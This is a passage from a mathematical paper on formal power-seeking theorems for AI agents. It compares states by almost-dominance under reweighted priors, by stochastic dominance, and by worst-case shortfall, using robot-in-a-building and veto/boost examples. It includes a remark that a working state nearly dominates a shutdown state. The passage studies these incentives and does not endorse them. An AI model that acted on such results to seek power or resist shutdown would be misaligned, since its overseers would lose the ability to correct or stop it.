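A reweighting of the base prior multiplies the probability of each goal by a positive weight and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Its factor is the largest weight divided by the smallest. The following derivation shows that, for any tolerance ε between 0 and 1/2, the violation ratio of s over s′ is at most ε exactly when s has at least as high an average attainable value under every reweighting with a factor of at most

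K = (1 − ε)/ε

Suppose the weights lie between m and M, where M ≤ Km. In the weighted total of g, the goals that favour s contribute at least mP, and the goals that favour s′ subtract at most MN. Since M ≤ Km, the total is at least m(P − KN). If the violation ratio is at most ε, then (1 − ε)N ≤ εP, or equivalently KN ≤ P, so the total cannot be negative. Rescaling the probabilities does not change the sign of the total.

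For the converse, suppose the ratio is greater than ε, so that P < KN. If every goal that favours s′ has weight K and every other goal has weight 1, the total is P − KN, which is negative, so s′ has the higher average.

The kitchen's ratio of 1/4 gives K = 3. The dead end is better for one third of goals, because each of the three draws is equally likely to be the largest. In the worst case, the weights of those goals triple relative to the rest, which makes them 60% of the prior, and the dead end still only ties with the kitchen.

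| Tolerance ε | Factor K | Highest probability that goals with 10% of the base prior can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 19 | 68% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 31% |
| 1/3 | 2 | 18% |

The last column follows from the odds. Goals with 10% of the base prior have odds of 1 to 9, and a reweighting can raise these to at most K to 9. If each goal's weight could be too high or too low by up to a factor of 2, the reweighting factors range from 1/2 to 2, so we need K = 4.

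The same mathematics appears in finance and statistics as expectiles. An expectile is a cautious average, the number e for which the average excess above e is K times the average shortfall below e. Delbaen (2013), in *A Remark on the Structure of Expectiles*, describes it as the lowest mean under any reweighting within the factor K, and proves that the extreme reweightings use only two weights. When P = KN, the expectile of g is zero, so applying the theorem for states means checking whether the expectile is negative.

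*Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2025) connects expectiles to a theory of people who mind disappointment more than they enjoy a pleasant surprise. Such a person acts as if an adversary could raise the odds of any one event by a fixed factor. The adversary does the most harm by raising the odds of a disappointing outcome, just as the worst reweighting raises the odds of the goals that favour s′. Suppose the factor is 4 and the person has a sure outcome halfway in utility between a prize and nothing. They would trade it for a gamble between the prize and nothing only if the chance of winning were at least 80%.

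Almost-dominance between states lies between two rankings we already have. As the tolerance approaches 1/2, the factor approaches 1, and the order becomes a comparison of POWER under the base prior. A ratio of zero means that goals that favour s′ have zero probability. If the base prior gives some probability to every region of goals, no such goals exist, because any goal very close to one that favours s′ would favour it too. In that case, the order at zero tolerance is the strict power order.

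The strict power order leaves the junction and the kitchen unranked, but a small tolerance is enough to rank the junction higher. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the rewards are still independent and uniform. From the junction, the robot can go to the better of the kitchen and the library, but it first spends a step in the hallway. It therefore loses 0.01 times the amount by which the better room's reward exceeds the hallway's. In this average and the next, cases where the first reward is lower count as zero. The larger of two draws exceeds a third by 1/4 on average, as in the comparison with the dead end, so N is at most 0.0025. The robot can instead enter the dead end, whose reward exceeds the better room's by 1/12 on average, so P is at least 1/12. The violation ratio is below 3%, and the junction stays ahead under any reweighting of the prior within a factor of 33.

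### The veto and the boost under uniform utilities

In state A the agent can veto one of three outcomes, and in state B it can boost one. By the gap formula, A's lead is 0.2d₂ − 0.1d₁. Let R be the difference between the best and worst utilities, and let the middle utility lie a fraction x of the way up from the worst to the best. Then d₂ = xR and d₁ = (1 − x)R, so

g = (0.3x − 0.1)R

If the utilities are independent uniform draws, x is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the value of R, and R averages 1/2. The line 0.3x − 0.1 is negative for x below 1/3, and the area between it and zero there is 1/60. For x above 1/3 the line is positive, and the area is 1/15. Multiplying both areas by the average of R gives N = 1/120 and P = 1/30, so the violation ratio of A over B is 1/5.

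One third of goals favour B, by an average of 0.025, and the other two thirds favour A, by an average of 0.05. A's average therefore stays at least as high as B's under any reweighting that changes the relative weights of goals by at most a factor of 4. In the worst case, goals that favour B make up two thirds of the new prior. The two states then have equal averages, although an agent with a goal drawn from this prior would choose B two times out of three.

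The ranking by average attainable value is more robust than the prediction that an agent will probably choose A, which is the kind of prediction found in Tarsney's propositions. To test the prediction's robustness, we can replace g with +1 for every goal that favours A and −1 for every goal that favours B. The theorem then applies to the share of goals on each side. The violation ratio is 1/3, so the prediction holds only up to a factor of 2.

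Tarsney's conditions on the prior set no limit on the factor, which is why no complete ranking could satisfy them. One of the priors in that proof put a probability of 0.99 on goals very close to "one good outcome" and spread the rest evenly over all goals. Suppose "very close" means that the good outcome has a utility of at least 0.9 and the other two outcomes have utilities of at most 0.1. These goals make up 0.3% of the uniform prior, so the reweighting has a factor of about 33,000.

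### How the ratio depends on the base prior

Now let the base prior give probability 1/2 to goals with one good outcome and 1/2 to goals with one bad outcome. A's lead is −0.1 for the first kind and +0.2 for the second, so the violation ratio is 0.1/0.3 = 1/3 and the factor is 2. We get the same ratio if we treat the three ranks as equally spaced amounts of money and apply the definition for lotteries. (The share of goals that favour B under uniform utilities also happens to be 1/3, but that is a coincidence.)

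The difference between 1/5 and 1/3 comes from cancellation within individual goals. Each gap has the same average size under both base priors, so POWER ranks A above B under both. But with uniform utilities, nearly every goal has both gaps, and the loss from one partly cancels the gain from the other before we count violations. If every goal is one of the two extreme kinds, each has only one gap, so nothing cancels. A tolerance of 1/4 would therefore rank A above B under the uniform prior but leave them unranked under the prior with only extreme goals.

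The choice of base prior matters even more when there are many outcomes. In the version with n outcomes, we scale the best utility to 1 and the worst to 0, and let S be the sum of the others. The veto's lead over the boost is then proportional to 3S + 5 − 2n. If the utilities are independent uniform draws, S is a sum of n − 2 independent uniform draws, so we can calculate the violation ratios exactly.

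| Number of outcomes | State with the higher average | Violation ratio of that state over the other | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A (veto) | 0.20 | 4 |
| 4 | tie | 0.50 | 1 |
| 5 | B (boost) | 0.30 | 2.3 |
| 10 | B (boost) | 0.04 | 24 |

With ten outcomes, the boost's lead seems very secure, largely because independent draws make easy-to-please agents rare. An agent prefers the veto only if S is above 5, and S is usually close to its mean of 4. Goals that give nine outcomes at least 0.9 and the tenth at most 0.1 have a base probability of one in a billion, which is still tiny when multiplied by 24. Yet someone might think that most agents have goals like these and that the rest have one good outcome. The veto gains about 1/12 for an agent with one bad outcome, and the boost gains 5/36 for an agent with one good outcome, so the veto has the higher average if more than about 5/8 of agents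 have one bad outcome. No such prior is within a factor of 24 of the uniform one.

### Rescaled goals and new evidence

Multiplying all the rewards in a goal by the same positive number doesn't change what an agent with that goal will do. But it multiplies g by that number, so it affects averages exactly as a change in the goal's probability would. The factor K therefore covers errors in probability and scale together. If K is 4, for example, the relative probabilities of goals can be wrong by a factor of 2 and their relative scales by another factor of 2.

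Some natural rescalings are not bounded by any fixed factor. For example, scaling every goal to run from exactly 0 to 1 divides its utilities by R, which can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing. In the veto-and-boost example, the ratio still stays at 1/5 because x does not depend on R.

Evidence about an agent's goal also reweights the prior, because Bayes' theorem multiplies each goal's probability by the probability of the evidence given that goal. A therefore stays ahead of B after any single observation that is at most four times as likely under one goal as under another.

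Statisticians who study how much their conclusions depend on a prior use similar sets of priors, called density ratio classes. Each class has a lower and an upper bound function, which here are multiples of the base prior. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) points out that updating every prior in such a class on the same data gives another density ratio class. In our case the factor also stays the same, because the evidence multiplies the base prior and every alternative by the same amount at each goal.

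But the violation ratio can change. Suppose we observe something twice as likely under every goal that favours B as under every other goal. This doubles N relative to P and raises the ratio of A over B from 1/5 to 1/3. A still has the higher average, but its lead now survives further reweighting of the goals only up to a factor of 2.

### Why the order has no cycles

For a fixed base prior and tolerance, almost-dominance between states is transitive for the same reason that almost dominance between lotteries is. By the theorem, almost-dominance between states requires the same ranking under every prior in a fixed class, just as almost dominance between lotteries requires it under every utility function in a fixed class.

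Counting how many goals favour each state does not guarantee this. One example has three states in which the agent has no choices, and three equally likely goals that each reward a single outcome.

| Goal | State X | State Y | State Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first outcome | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Only the second outcome | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Only the third outcome | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Y is better than X for two of the three goals, Z is better than Y for two, and X is better than Z for two, so a majority rule ranks the states in a cycle. All three states have an average of 1/3, so every violation ratio is 1/2, and almost-dominance leaves all three pairs unranked at any tolerance below 1/2.

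Turner and colleagues compare their counting method to a vote among relabelled priors, and note that a majority for each comparison between two states does not guarantee a majority for the whole order. Most of these priors give the dead end no more POWER than the parlour, and most give the parlour no more than the kitchen, but the two majorities need not be the same priors.

Counting goals also ignores how much value is gained or lost under each one. In Turner and colleagues' example of a detour, the action that leads to more POWER is optimal for only a third of goals. Yet the state it leads to offers every worthwhile long-run option that the other state offers. As the agent becomes more patient, the value lost to the delay under the other goals becomes negligible, and the violation ratio approaches zero. Turner and colleagues explain the difference by saying that the probability of being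 optimal reflects median value, while POWER reflects the mean. An advantage of counting is that rescaling a goal cannot change the result.

### Bringing back the prior

Almost-dominance requires a prior over goals, which the strict power order does not. Oberman calls a prior over rewards "the known weak point" of theorems about power-seeking. In Oberman's model, a measure of power must not depend on such a prior, because the person whose power it measures has one particular utility function.

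Thorstad objects that counting relabelled goals gives little evidence about which goals an agent is likely to have. Suppose someone assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the two numbers gives another possible set of values, but it doesn't follow that the person could easily have had them. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more relabelled sets of values that favour crime, without making the person much more likely to have any of them.

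Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues similarly that a theorem that assumes almost nothing about the designers of artificial agents can show at most that they need to use some judgement, whereas we want to know what will happen given the choices they are likely to make. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that this may be hard. Tarsney likewise sees finding well-motivated assumptions about the distribution of goals as the main challenge for quantitative predictions.

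The violation ratio measures how much error in the prior a ranking survives. Under uniform utilities, POWER is 0.625 for A and 0.6 for B, but we can't tell from these values whether a slightly different prior would reverse the order. The ranking holds for every prior within a factor of 4 of the base prior, so people whose priors all lie in that range can accept it.

This reply is more convincing when the base prior already reflects what we know about how the agent got its goals. If a normal upbringing makes the original values in Thorstad's example a thousand times as likely as the swapped ones, a prior that treats them as equally likely is wrong by a factor of a thousand. Only rankings with a violation ratio below about 0.001 are sure to hold despite an error of that size.

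### Agents with a single goal

A more serious problem is that a limit on the factor excludes single-minded agents. The kitchen keeps its lead over the dead end even if the weight on every goal that favours the dead end is tripled. But we saw earlier that the lead disappears if the prior gives a probability of just 1/7 to the one goal that rewards only the dead end. The two results are consistent because this goal has a probability of zero under the uniform prior, so multiplying its weight by any factor cannot raise it to 1/7.

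Including goals that value almost nothing but the dead end makes little difference. Goals that give the dead end at least 0.9 and each of the other seven states at most 0.1 have a base probability of one in a hundred million, which is still negligible when tripled. But real agents may well have such goals. Tarsney mentions the stock example of an AI that only wants to maximise paperclips, and a person may urgently need one particular thing.

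The limit also excludes priors that rule some goals out, because every weight has to be positive. Delbaen compares the expectile with a more severe measure, the tail expectation, which limits how much any probability can rise but allows others to fall to zero. If the goals in the veto-and-boost example are scaled to run from 0 to 1 and no probability can rise by more than half, the worst prior keeps only the two thirds of goals with the lowest x, which already removes A's lead. A reweighting with a factor of 4 can double some probabilities, but A stays level with B because the reweighting can at most halve the others.

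If we take a single-minded goal seriously, we can include it in the base prior. The table shows how this affects the kitchen's lead over the dead end when the rest of the base prior consists of independent uniform rewards.

| Base probability of the goal that rewards only the dead end | Factor that the kitchen's lead survives |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 1% | 2.7 |
| 5% | 1.8 |
| 10% | 1.3 |
| 1/7 | 1 |

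With a base probability of 5%, for example, N is 0.95/12 + 0.05, or about 0.129, and P is 0.95/4, or about 0.238. The ranking still holds, but only if the error in the rest of the prior is much smaller. Someone who sets no limit on this goal's weight has to go back to the strict power order, which leaves the kitchen and the dead end unranked.

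## Dominance between the distributions of attainable value

The strict power order and almost-dominance both compare two states goal by goal. We can instead compare only the sizes of the attainable values, ignoring which goal each value belongs to. If we draw a goal at random from the prior, its attainable value from a given state is a random number. Each state therefore gives a lottery over values, and we can compare two such lotteries by stochastic dominance.

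One state dominates another in distribution if, for every threshold t, the agent can attain more than t for at least as large a share of goals. Under independent uniform rewards, with values normalised as in POWER, the kitchen dominates the dead end, although the strict power order leaves the pair unranked. The kitchen's value is the larger of two draws and the dead end's is a single draw, so they are at most t with probability t² and t respectively, and t² never exceeds t between 0 and 1. For example, the robot can get more than 1/2 for 75% of goals from the kitchen and 50% from the dead end, and more than 0.9 for 19% from the kitchen and 10% from the dead end.

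### Combining values across goals

To average over goals, we have to choose how much a gain on a well-served goal counts compared with a gain on a badly served one. We can describe this choice by an increasing function f and take the average of f(V), where V is the attainable value. POWER uses the plain average, f(v) = v. Another measure might count the goals for which the agent can attain more than 0.9, so that f jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.9. By the same equivalence as for money, one state dominates another in the first order exactly when its average of f(V) is at least as high for every increasing f, so when dominance holds we can rank the two states without choosing f.

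Second-order dominance requires agreement only among concave functions, which give extra weight to goals that the state serves badly. Suppose four goals are equally likely, and their attainable values are 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 from a workshop and 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 from an office. The workshop has the higher best value and the office has the higher worst value, so first-order dominance does not rank them. But the office dominates in the second order, because its running totals, added from the lowest value up, are 0.3, 0.7, 1.2 and 1.9, and each is higher than the workshop's 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.8.

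Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, make the same kind of comparison between language models, with test items in place of goals. They combine several metrics into one score for each answer and compare the distributions of scores. First-order dominance gave no clear order, while second-order dominance, which compares the average of the worst results, separated the models better. Flan-T5 ranked close to last under the dominance rankings but sixth by the commonly used win rate, which doesn't measure how badly a model fails.

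### More resting places

A resting place is a state in which the agent can stay for ever. Suppose the agent can enter any of k resting places in one step from one state, and any of j from another, where j < k. It can reach no other states from either. Its normalised attainable value from each state is the highest reward among the resting places available there, since it can go to the best one and stay.

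The state with k places dominates the state with j in distribution whenever rewards are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the rewards of any two states leaves the prior unchanged. For every goal, the best of all k places is at least as good as the best of any fixed j of them. By exchangeability, the best of those j has the same distribution as the best of the j places available from the other state. The best of all k is therefore at least as likely to exceed any threshold.

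The rewards need not be independent. If exactly one of the building's eight states has a reward of 1, and each is equally likely to be that state, the robot can attain 1 with probability 2/8 from the kitchen and 1/8 from the dead end. If rewards are independent and uniform, the distribution functions are tᵏ and tʲ.

The proof extends to any state whose options include a relabelled copy of another state's options. Under an exchangeable prior, a relabelled goal is as likely as the original, so the copy has the same distribution of values as the original options, and further options cannot lower the attainable value. From the parlour, the robot can stay, as in the dead end, or alternate between two rooms. From the kitchen, it can likewise stay or alternate between two rooms, and it can also move to the library and stay there. The kitchen therefore dominates the parlour, and the parlour dominates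 the dead end, at every discount rate and under every exchangeable prior.

Turner and colleagues prove the corresponding result for POWER, which is an inequality that holds for most relabelled priors. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, relabelling leaves the prior unchanged, so the inequality holds for that prior itself. The argument above extends this inequality from the average to the whole distribution.

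Neither the junction nor the kitchen dominates the other, even under independent uniform rewards. With γ = 0.99, the robot can get more than 1/2 for about 95% of goals from the junction, compared with 75% from the kitchen. But it can get more than 0.995 for only about 0.9% of goals from the junction, compared with 1.0% from the kitchen. To get more than 0.995 by going through a hallway, it needs a high reward in the hallway as well as in the room.

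### How many more pairs this ranks

We can roughly estimate how much comparability we gain with a simple null model. Suppose there are n equally likely goals, and the attainable values from two states are 2n independent draws from the same continuous distribution. The first state is better for any given goal with probability 1/2, so it is better for all of them with probability 1/2ⁿ. The same is true of the second state, so the goal-by-goal comparison ranks the pair with probability 2¹⁻ⁿ.

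Dominance between the distributions is a weaker condition. The first state dominates if its best value exceeds the second state's best, its second-best value exceeds the second state's second-best, and so on. If we list all 2n values from highest to lowest and label those from the first state S and those from the second T, the first state dominates exactly when the Ts never outnumber the Ss at any point down the list. With two goals, the possible orders are SSTT, STST, STTS, TSST, TSTS and TTSS, all equally likely. Only the first two meet the condition, so the probability that the first state dominates is 1/3.

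For the general case, we can count the orders that fail. Each has a first point at which the Ts lead by one. The labels after that point include one more S than T, so swapping S and T in all of them gives a list with n + 1 Ts and n − 1 Ss. Conversely, any list with these numbers has a first point at which the Ts lead by one, and swapping the later labels again gives back an order that fails. The number of failing orders is thus the number of ways to choose n + 1 positions out of 2n. The total number of orders is the number of ways to choose n positions out of 2n, so a fraction n/(n + 1) of them fail. The first state therefore dominates with probability 1/(n + 1), and the distributions rank the pair one way or the other with probability 2/(n + 1).

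| Number of goals | Ranked goal by goal | Ranked by distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% |
| 9 | 0.4% | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 10% |

del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán (2018), in *Some Indices to Measure Departures from Stochastic Order*, recount an early use of this comparison. In 1876, Charles Darwin asked Francis Galton about two samples of 15 measurements each. Galton sorted both samples, compared them rank by rank, and found the order reversed at only two ranks, which seemed to show a real difference. A theorem that Chung and Feller proved in 1949 implies that, without any real difference, the number of reversals is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 15. Two or fewer therefore have a probability of 3/16, which is less rare than Galton suspected.

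These percentages are not estimates for real states, because two real states' values for the same goal are usually correlated. Some goals are hard to achieve from anywhere. If nine goals differ in difficulty much more than the two states differ in value on any one goal, sorting the values puts the goals in the same order for both states. Comparing distributions is then the same as comparing goal by goal and ranks no more pairs. But a state that offers all of another's options ranks at least as high under both methods, however many goals there are.

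### The veto and the boost again

In the veto-and-boost example, state A dominates state B in distribution if the three utilities are independent uniform draws. This can be derived by sorting the utilities from best to worst. The sorted lists are spread evenly over a tetrahedron with corners (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and the attainable value changes linearly across it. At the four corners, the attainable value is 0, 1/2, 1 and 1 in state A, and 0, 3/5, 4/5 and 1 in state B.

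The goals with a value of at most t lie on one side of a flat cut. For small t, this cut separates a smaller tetrahedron at the corner (0, 0, 0). In state A, the three edges that meet there have 2t, t and t times their full length, so the smaller tetrahedron has a share of 2t³ of the volume. In state B the fractions are 5t/3, 5t/4 and t, which gives 25t³/12. Once the cut passes another corner, we correct for the part that would stick out of the tetrahedron. The chance that the value exceeds t is then:

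- In state A, 1 − 2t³ for t up to 1/2, and 6t(1 − t)² for higher t.
- In state B, 1 − 25t³/12 for t up to 3/5, the same expression plus (125/6)(t − 3/5)³ for t between 3/5 and 4/5, and (25/2)(1 − t)³ for higher t.

| Threshold t | Chance of attaining more than t in A | Chance of attaining more than t in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.6 | 57.6% | 55.0% |
| 0.7 | 37.8% | 30.6% |
| 0.8 | 19.2% | 10.0% |
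| 0.9 | 5.4% | 1.3% |

A's chance is at least as high at every other threshold. Up to 3/5, its lead is at least t³/12. Between 3/5 and 4/5, the lead is t³/12 + (2t − 1)³ − (125/6)(t − 3/5)³. Since 125/6 is less than 27, the subtracted term is at most (3t − 9/5)³, which is no more than (2t − 1)³ for t up to 4/5. Above 4/5, the lead is (1 − t)²(18.5t − 12.5), which is not negative. So A ranks at least as high under every increasing way of combining the values, including the plain average, where A has 0.625 against 0.6.

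This result depends on the prior. If exactly one outcome is good, the agent can attain 3/5 in state B and only 1/2 in state A, whichever outcome it is, so B dominates A. If goals with one good outcome and goals with one bad outcome are equally likely, the attainable values are 1/2 and 1 in A, and 3/5 and 4/5 in B. Neither state then dominates, even in the second order, because A has the lower worst value but the higher average. Dominance in distribution removes the need to choose f, but it does not protect against the kind of errors in the prior that the factor K measures.

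### Losing track of the goals

Suppose there are three equally likely goals.

| Goal | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1 |
| Average | 2.1 | 2 |

The first state's values, sorted from highest to lowest, are 3.1, 2.1 and 1.1, and the second state's are 3, 2 and 1. The first state dominates in distribution, yet it is worse for two of the three goals. An agent that knows its goal chooses the second state with probability 2/3.

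The ranking still matters to an agent that must choose before it learns its goal. If the values are on a common scale, such an agent should prefer the first state, because its prospects depend only on the distribution. But a person who already has the second goal loses 0.9 by moving to the first state, and doesn't benefit from how well that state would have served the third goal.

As del Barrio and colleagues point out, how often one outcome exceeds another depends on the coupling. If we pair values by rank, the second state in the example never has the higher value. If we draw a separate goal for each state, it has the higher value in three of the nine combinations. If we use the same goal for both, the relevant comparison for an agent with a known goal, it has the higher value for two of the three goals.

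Permuted inclusion has the same problem. It guarantees dominance in distribution under every symmetric prior, whatever the relabelling, by the argument about relabelled copies. But dominance in distribution is not enough to predict the agent's choice, so Tarsney's prediction can fail when the relabelling cycles three outcomes.

Turner and colleagues say that the probability of being optimal measures "median" value and POWER measures the mean, but this median must be that of the difference between two states. In the table, the differences are −0.9, −0.9 and +2.1, with a median of −0.9 and a mean of +0.1. The states' own medians, 2.1 and 2, give the opposite order. The same happens in Turner and colleagues' detour example, where the values are the best of three draws and the best of two. The state with more POWER also has the higher median, about 0.79 against 0.71, but the action that leads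 to it is optimal for only a third of goals. Dominance in distribution guarantees that the dominant state's mean and median are at least as high as the other's, but it doesn't determine the sign of the median difference.

Because this comparison ignores which goal is which, its ranking also depends on how we scale and count the goals. If we multiply all rewards in the third goal by 10, an agent with that goal behaves exactly as before. But the values become 1.1, 2.1 and 31 for the first state and 2, 3 and 10 for the second, so neither dominates. The same happens if we list the second goal twice, as two minor variants. The sorted values are then 3.1, 2.1, 2.1 and 1.1 against 3, 3, 2 and 1, and the first state is behind at the second rank. The goal-by-goal comparison doesn't rank the original pair, but neither change can affect any ranking it does make.

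### Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, design an objective for an AI system that is meant to increase people's power without guessing what they want. A goal in their model is a set of states that a person might want to reach. For each goal, the system estimates the probability V that the person would reach it, allowing for habits, mistakes and other people's behaviour. It then combines these probabilities into

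W = log₂ Σ V^ζ

where the sum runs over all possible goals and ζ is a number greater than 1. A person who can choose between k goals and reach any of them for certain has a power of log₂ k, so two such goals give one bit.

The sum follows from a few requirements. The measure should not depend on the labels of the goals, should change continuously, should rise with each probability, and should rank two situations without regard to goals that are equally attainable in both. Together these imply that the measure transforms each probability by the same increasing function, adds the results and applies another increasing function to the total. Heitzig and Potham choose a power of V as the inner function so that multiplying all the probabilities by a common factor leaves the system's policy unchanged. They use a logarithm as the outer function, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. They set the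 exponent ζ above 1 to favour reliability, so a choice between two certain outcomes counts for more than a choice between two coin tosses that lead to four different outcomes. The sum is 2 for the certain outcomes and 4 × (1/2)^ζ for the coin tosses, so with ζ = 2 the person has one bit of power in the first case and none in the second.

If one situation dominates another in distribution, with each goal counted equally, the person has at least as much power in the first for every ζ and for every other pair of increasing functions. The comparison then doesn't depend on the exponent, the logarithm, or a decision about whether to favour reliability. It still depends on the list of goals and the model of how the person behaves. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* warns that the list can distort the measure, because some goals may come in many more variations than others.

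Heitzig and Potham tested their objective in a small simulated grid where a locked door blocked a person's way. The robot was not told which cell the person wanted to reach and treated every open cell as a possible goal, with ζ set to 2. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. If unlocking the door makes new cells reachable without making any other cell harder to reach, it increases the person's power for any ζ, so the robot's preference for an open door would not depend on setting ζ to 2.

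In other cases the exponent decides the ranking. With ζ = 1, the sum is 1.8 for the workshop and 1.9 for the office, so the office ranks higher. With ζ = 2, the sums are 1.16 and 0.99, so the workshop ranks higher. The ranking changes at a ζ of about 1.34. Second-order dominance favours the office, but it doesn't apply here because it assumes a concave function, and V^ζ is convex for ζ above 1. *A Fair Objective* derives this convexity from its axiom about moving chances of success towards more attainable goals. Its other axioms lead to the power function and the logarithm but leave ζ open. The paper suggests ζ = 2, partly because the measure then runs from −log₂ k to log₂ k when the goals divide the possible outcomes into k groups.

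The choice of ζ also determines how many options the system offers. Suppose a person is 11 times as likely to pick the option they want as any other single option on a menu. With k options, they get what they want with probability 11/(k + 10), so a longer menu covers more goals but makes each one less certain. A formula in both papers gives the best length as 10/(ζ − 1), which is ten options for ζ = 2 and five for ζ = 3. First-order dominance does not rank these two menus, because the shorter one gives a 73% chance of success for five goals and the longer one gives 55% for ten. The longer menu dominates in the second order because it covers more goals and has the higher total, and the same is true each time the menu is lengthened further. Someone who gives extra weight to badly served goals would therefore always prefer the longer menu, while the preference for reliability limits its length.

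Dominance also can't replace numerical measures of power when one person gains power and another loses it. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power so that taking away someone's last choice between two options, which reduces their power from one bit to zero, outweighs any gain to another person who already has at least one bit. Such a rule needs a number for each person. But if each person's distribution of V in one situation dominates their distribution in the other, any measure that rises with each person's power ranks the first situation at least as high.

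## Allowing a bounded shortfall on the worst goal

Dominance in distribution ignores which value belongs to which goal, while the strict power order can leave two states unranked because of a loss of 0.01 on a single goal. A compromise is to compare states goal by goal but ignore losses up to a fixed size.

We scale every goal so that its rewards or utilities lie between 0 and 1, and normalise attainable values as in POWER so that they also lie in this range. The worst-case shortfall of s against s′ is the most by which the attainable value of s falls below that of s′ on any such goal. In state C, an agent can give any one of three outcomes a probability of 0.98, and in state A it can veto one. We saw that the agent loses at most 0.01 by choosing C over A, so C has a shortfall of 0.01 against A. A has a shortfall of 0.48 against C, which occurs when the agent has one good outcome. If we tolerate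 a shortfall of 0.01, we can therefore rank C above A and not the reverse, without any prior over goals.

### Matching futures

Worst-case shortfall also measures how closely an agent in one state can imitate an agent in another. To show this, we drop the first step from each visit distribution and rescale the rest to add up to 1. A future f then gives each state x a share f(x) of the agent's time, and the value of f for a goal R is the sum of f(x)R(x) over all states. For goals over final outcomes, lotteries replace futures.

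The total variation distance between two distributions is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. The following derivation shows that the shortfall of s against s′ is at most δ exactly when every future available from s′ is within total variation distance δ of some future available from s.

Let f′ be a future from s′ and f a future from s. The value of f′ exceeds that of f by the sum of [f′(x) − f(x)]R(x) over all states x. The goal that maximizes this sum assigns reward 1 to every state where f′ spends more time than f, and 0 to the others. The sum is then the total excess time, which is the total variation distance between f′ and f.

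If every future from s′ has a match from s within δ, the shortfall is at most δ. For any goal, the best future from s′ has a match that earns at most δ less, and the best future from s earns at least as much as that match.

For the converse, suppose the shortfall is at most δ, and fix a future f′ from s′. For each goal, some future from s earns at most δ less than f′. But it may be a different future for each goal, and we need a single one that is close to f′. Imagine a game in which one player chooses a goal R, the other chooses a future f from s, and the first player wins the difference in value. This difference is linear in each player's choice, and both sets of choices are convex, closed and bounded. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it therefore makes no difference who chooses first:

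max over R of min over f of Σ [f′(x) − f(x)]R(x) = min over f of max over R of Σ [f′(x) − f(x)]R(x)

The left side is at most δ because it allows the future to depend on the goal. The right side is the total variation distance from f′ to the nearest future from s, so this distance is also at most δ. When δ = 0, s therefore offers every future that s′ offers, which is the condition for the strict power order.

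### Delays and recurring risks

Being able to reach a state limits the shortfall against it. Suppose the agent can get from s to s′ in k steps with certainty. It can go there first and then follow the best policy. Rewards along the way are never negative, and later rewards count γ^k times as much as they would from s′. If W is the normalised attainable value, then W(s) ≥ γ^k W(s′), and so

W(s′) − W(s) ≤ (1 − γ^k) W(s′) ≤ 1 − γ^k

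With γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.01 for one step, about 0.096 for ten steps and about 0.5 for 69 steps. If the arrival time is random, the bound uses the average of γ^k instead of γ^k itself. For example, with a 90% chance of arriving at the next step and a 10% chance of never arriving, the bound is 1 − 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.109.

With a tolerance of 0.02, the junction ranks above all seven other states in the building. From the junction, the robot can reach the dead end and both hallways in one step and the kitchen, library and parlour in two, and the parlour already ranks above the balcony. None of the seven ranks above the junction. The dead end is the only one of them from which the robot can earn any reward when the goal rewards only the dead end, and from there it earns nothing when the goal rewards every other state instead. Long-run average reward gives a similar ranking, but it ignores even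 very long delays, which here would lose the robot almost all of its reward.

The kitchen, the parlour and the dead end stay unranked among themselves at any tolerance below 1, because each can satisfy a goal that the others cannot. Such a tolerance can allow for a delay in reaching a goal, but not for being unable to reach it. Almost-dominance ranked the kitchen above the dead end by giving little weight to goals that only one of them can satisfy.

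A working robot that can enter a shutdown state in ten steps loses at most 0.096 by starting from work, even if its only goal is to be shut down. The working state therefore nearly dominates the shutdown state. The shutdown state has a shortfall of 1 if the working robot can enter some other state in one step and stay there. The bound 1 − γ^k still holds if the reward for the starting state counts. In that case the strict power order ranks no two different states, but the junction falls short of the dead end by only 0.01.

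Turner and colleagues prove a related bound on POWER. If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between b and c, their POWER differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). This follows from the one-step bound, which holds for every goal and so for any average over goals. The shortfall bound also covers moves that the agent cannot reverse, such as entering a shutdown state.

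A small risk that recurs at every step can reduce attainable value much more than a delay does. With γ = 0.99, a robot that wants to stay in the kitchen loses about half its attainable value if there is a 1% chance at each step that someone carries it to the dead end for good. Oberman uses a general bound for such cases. If two processes differ by at most κ in total variation at each step, their values, normalised to rewards per step, differ by at most κ/(1 − γ). For κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 this equals 1, so the bound doesn't limit the loss.

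### The veto and the boost

In state B the agent can raise the probability of one of three outcomes to 3/5. By the gap formula, A's lead over B is 0.2d₂ − 0.1d₁, where the utility gaps d₁ and d₂ add up to at most 1. A therefore falls short of B by at most 0.1, which happens when the agent has one good outcome, and B falls short of A by at most 0.2, which happens when the agent has one bad outcome.

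Matching lotteries gives the same numbers. The agent in A gets closest to (3/5, 1/5, 1/5) with (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), by vetoing one of the last two outcomes at random, so a probability of 0.1 has to move. The agent in B gets closest to (1/2, 1/2, 0) with (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), so a probability of 0.2 has to move.

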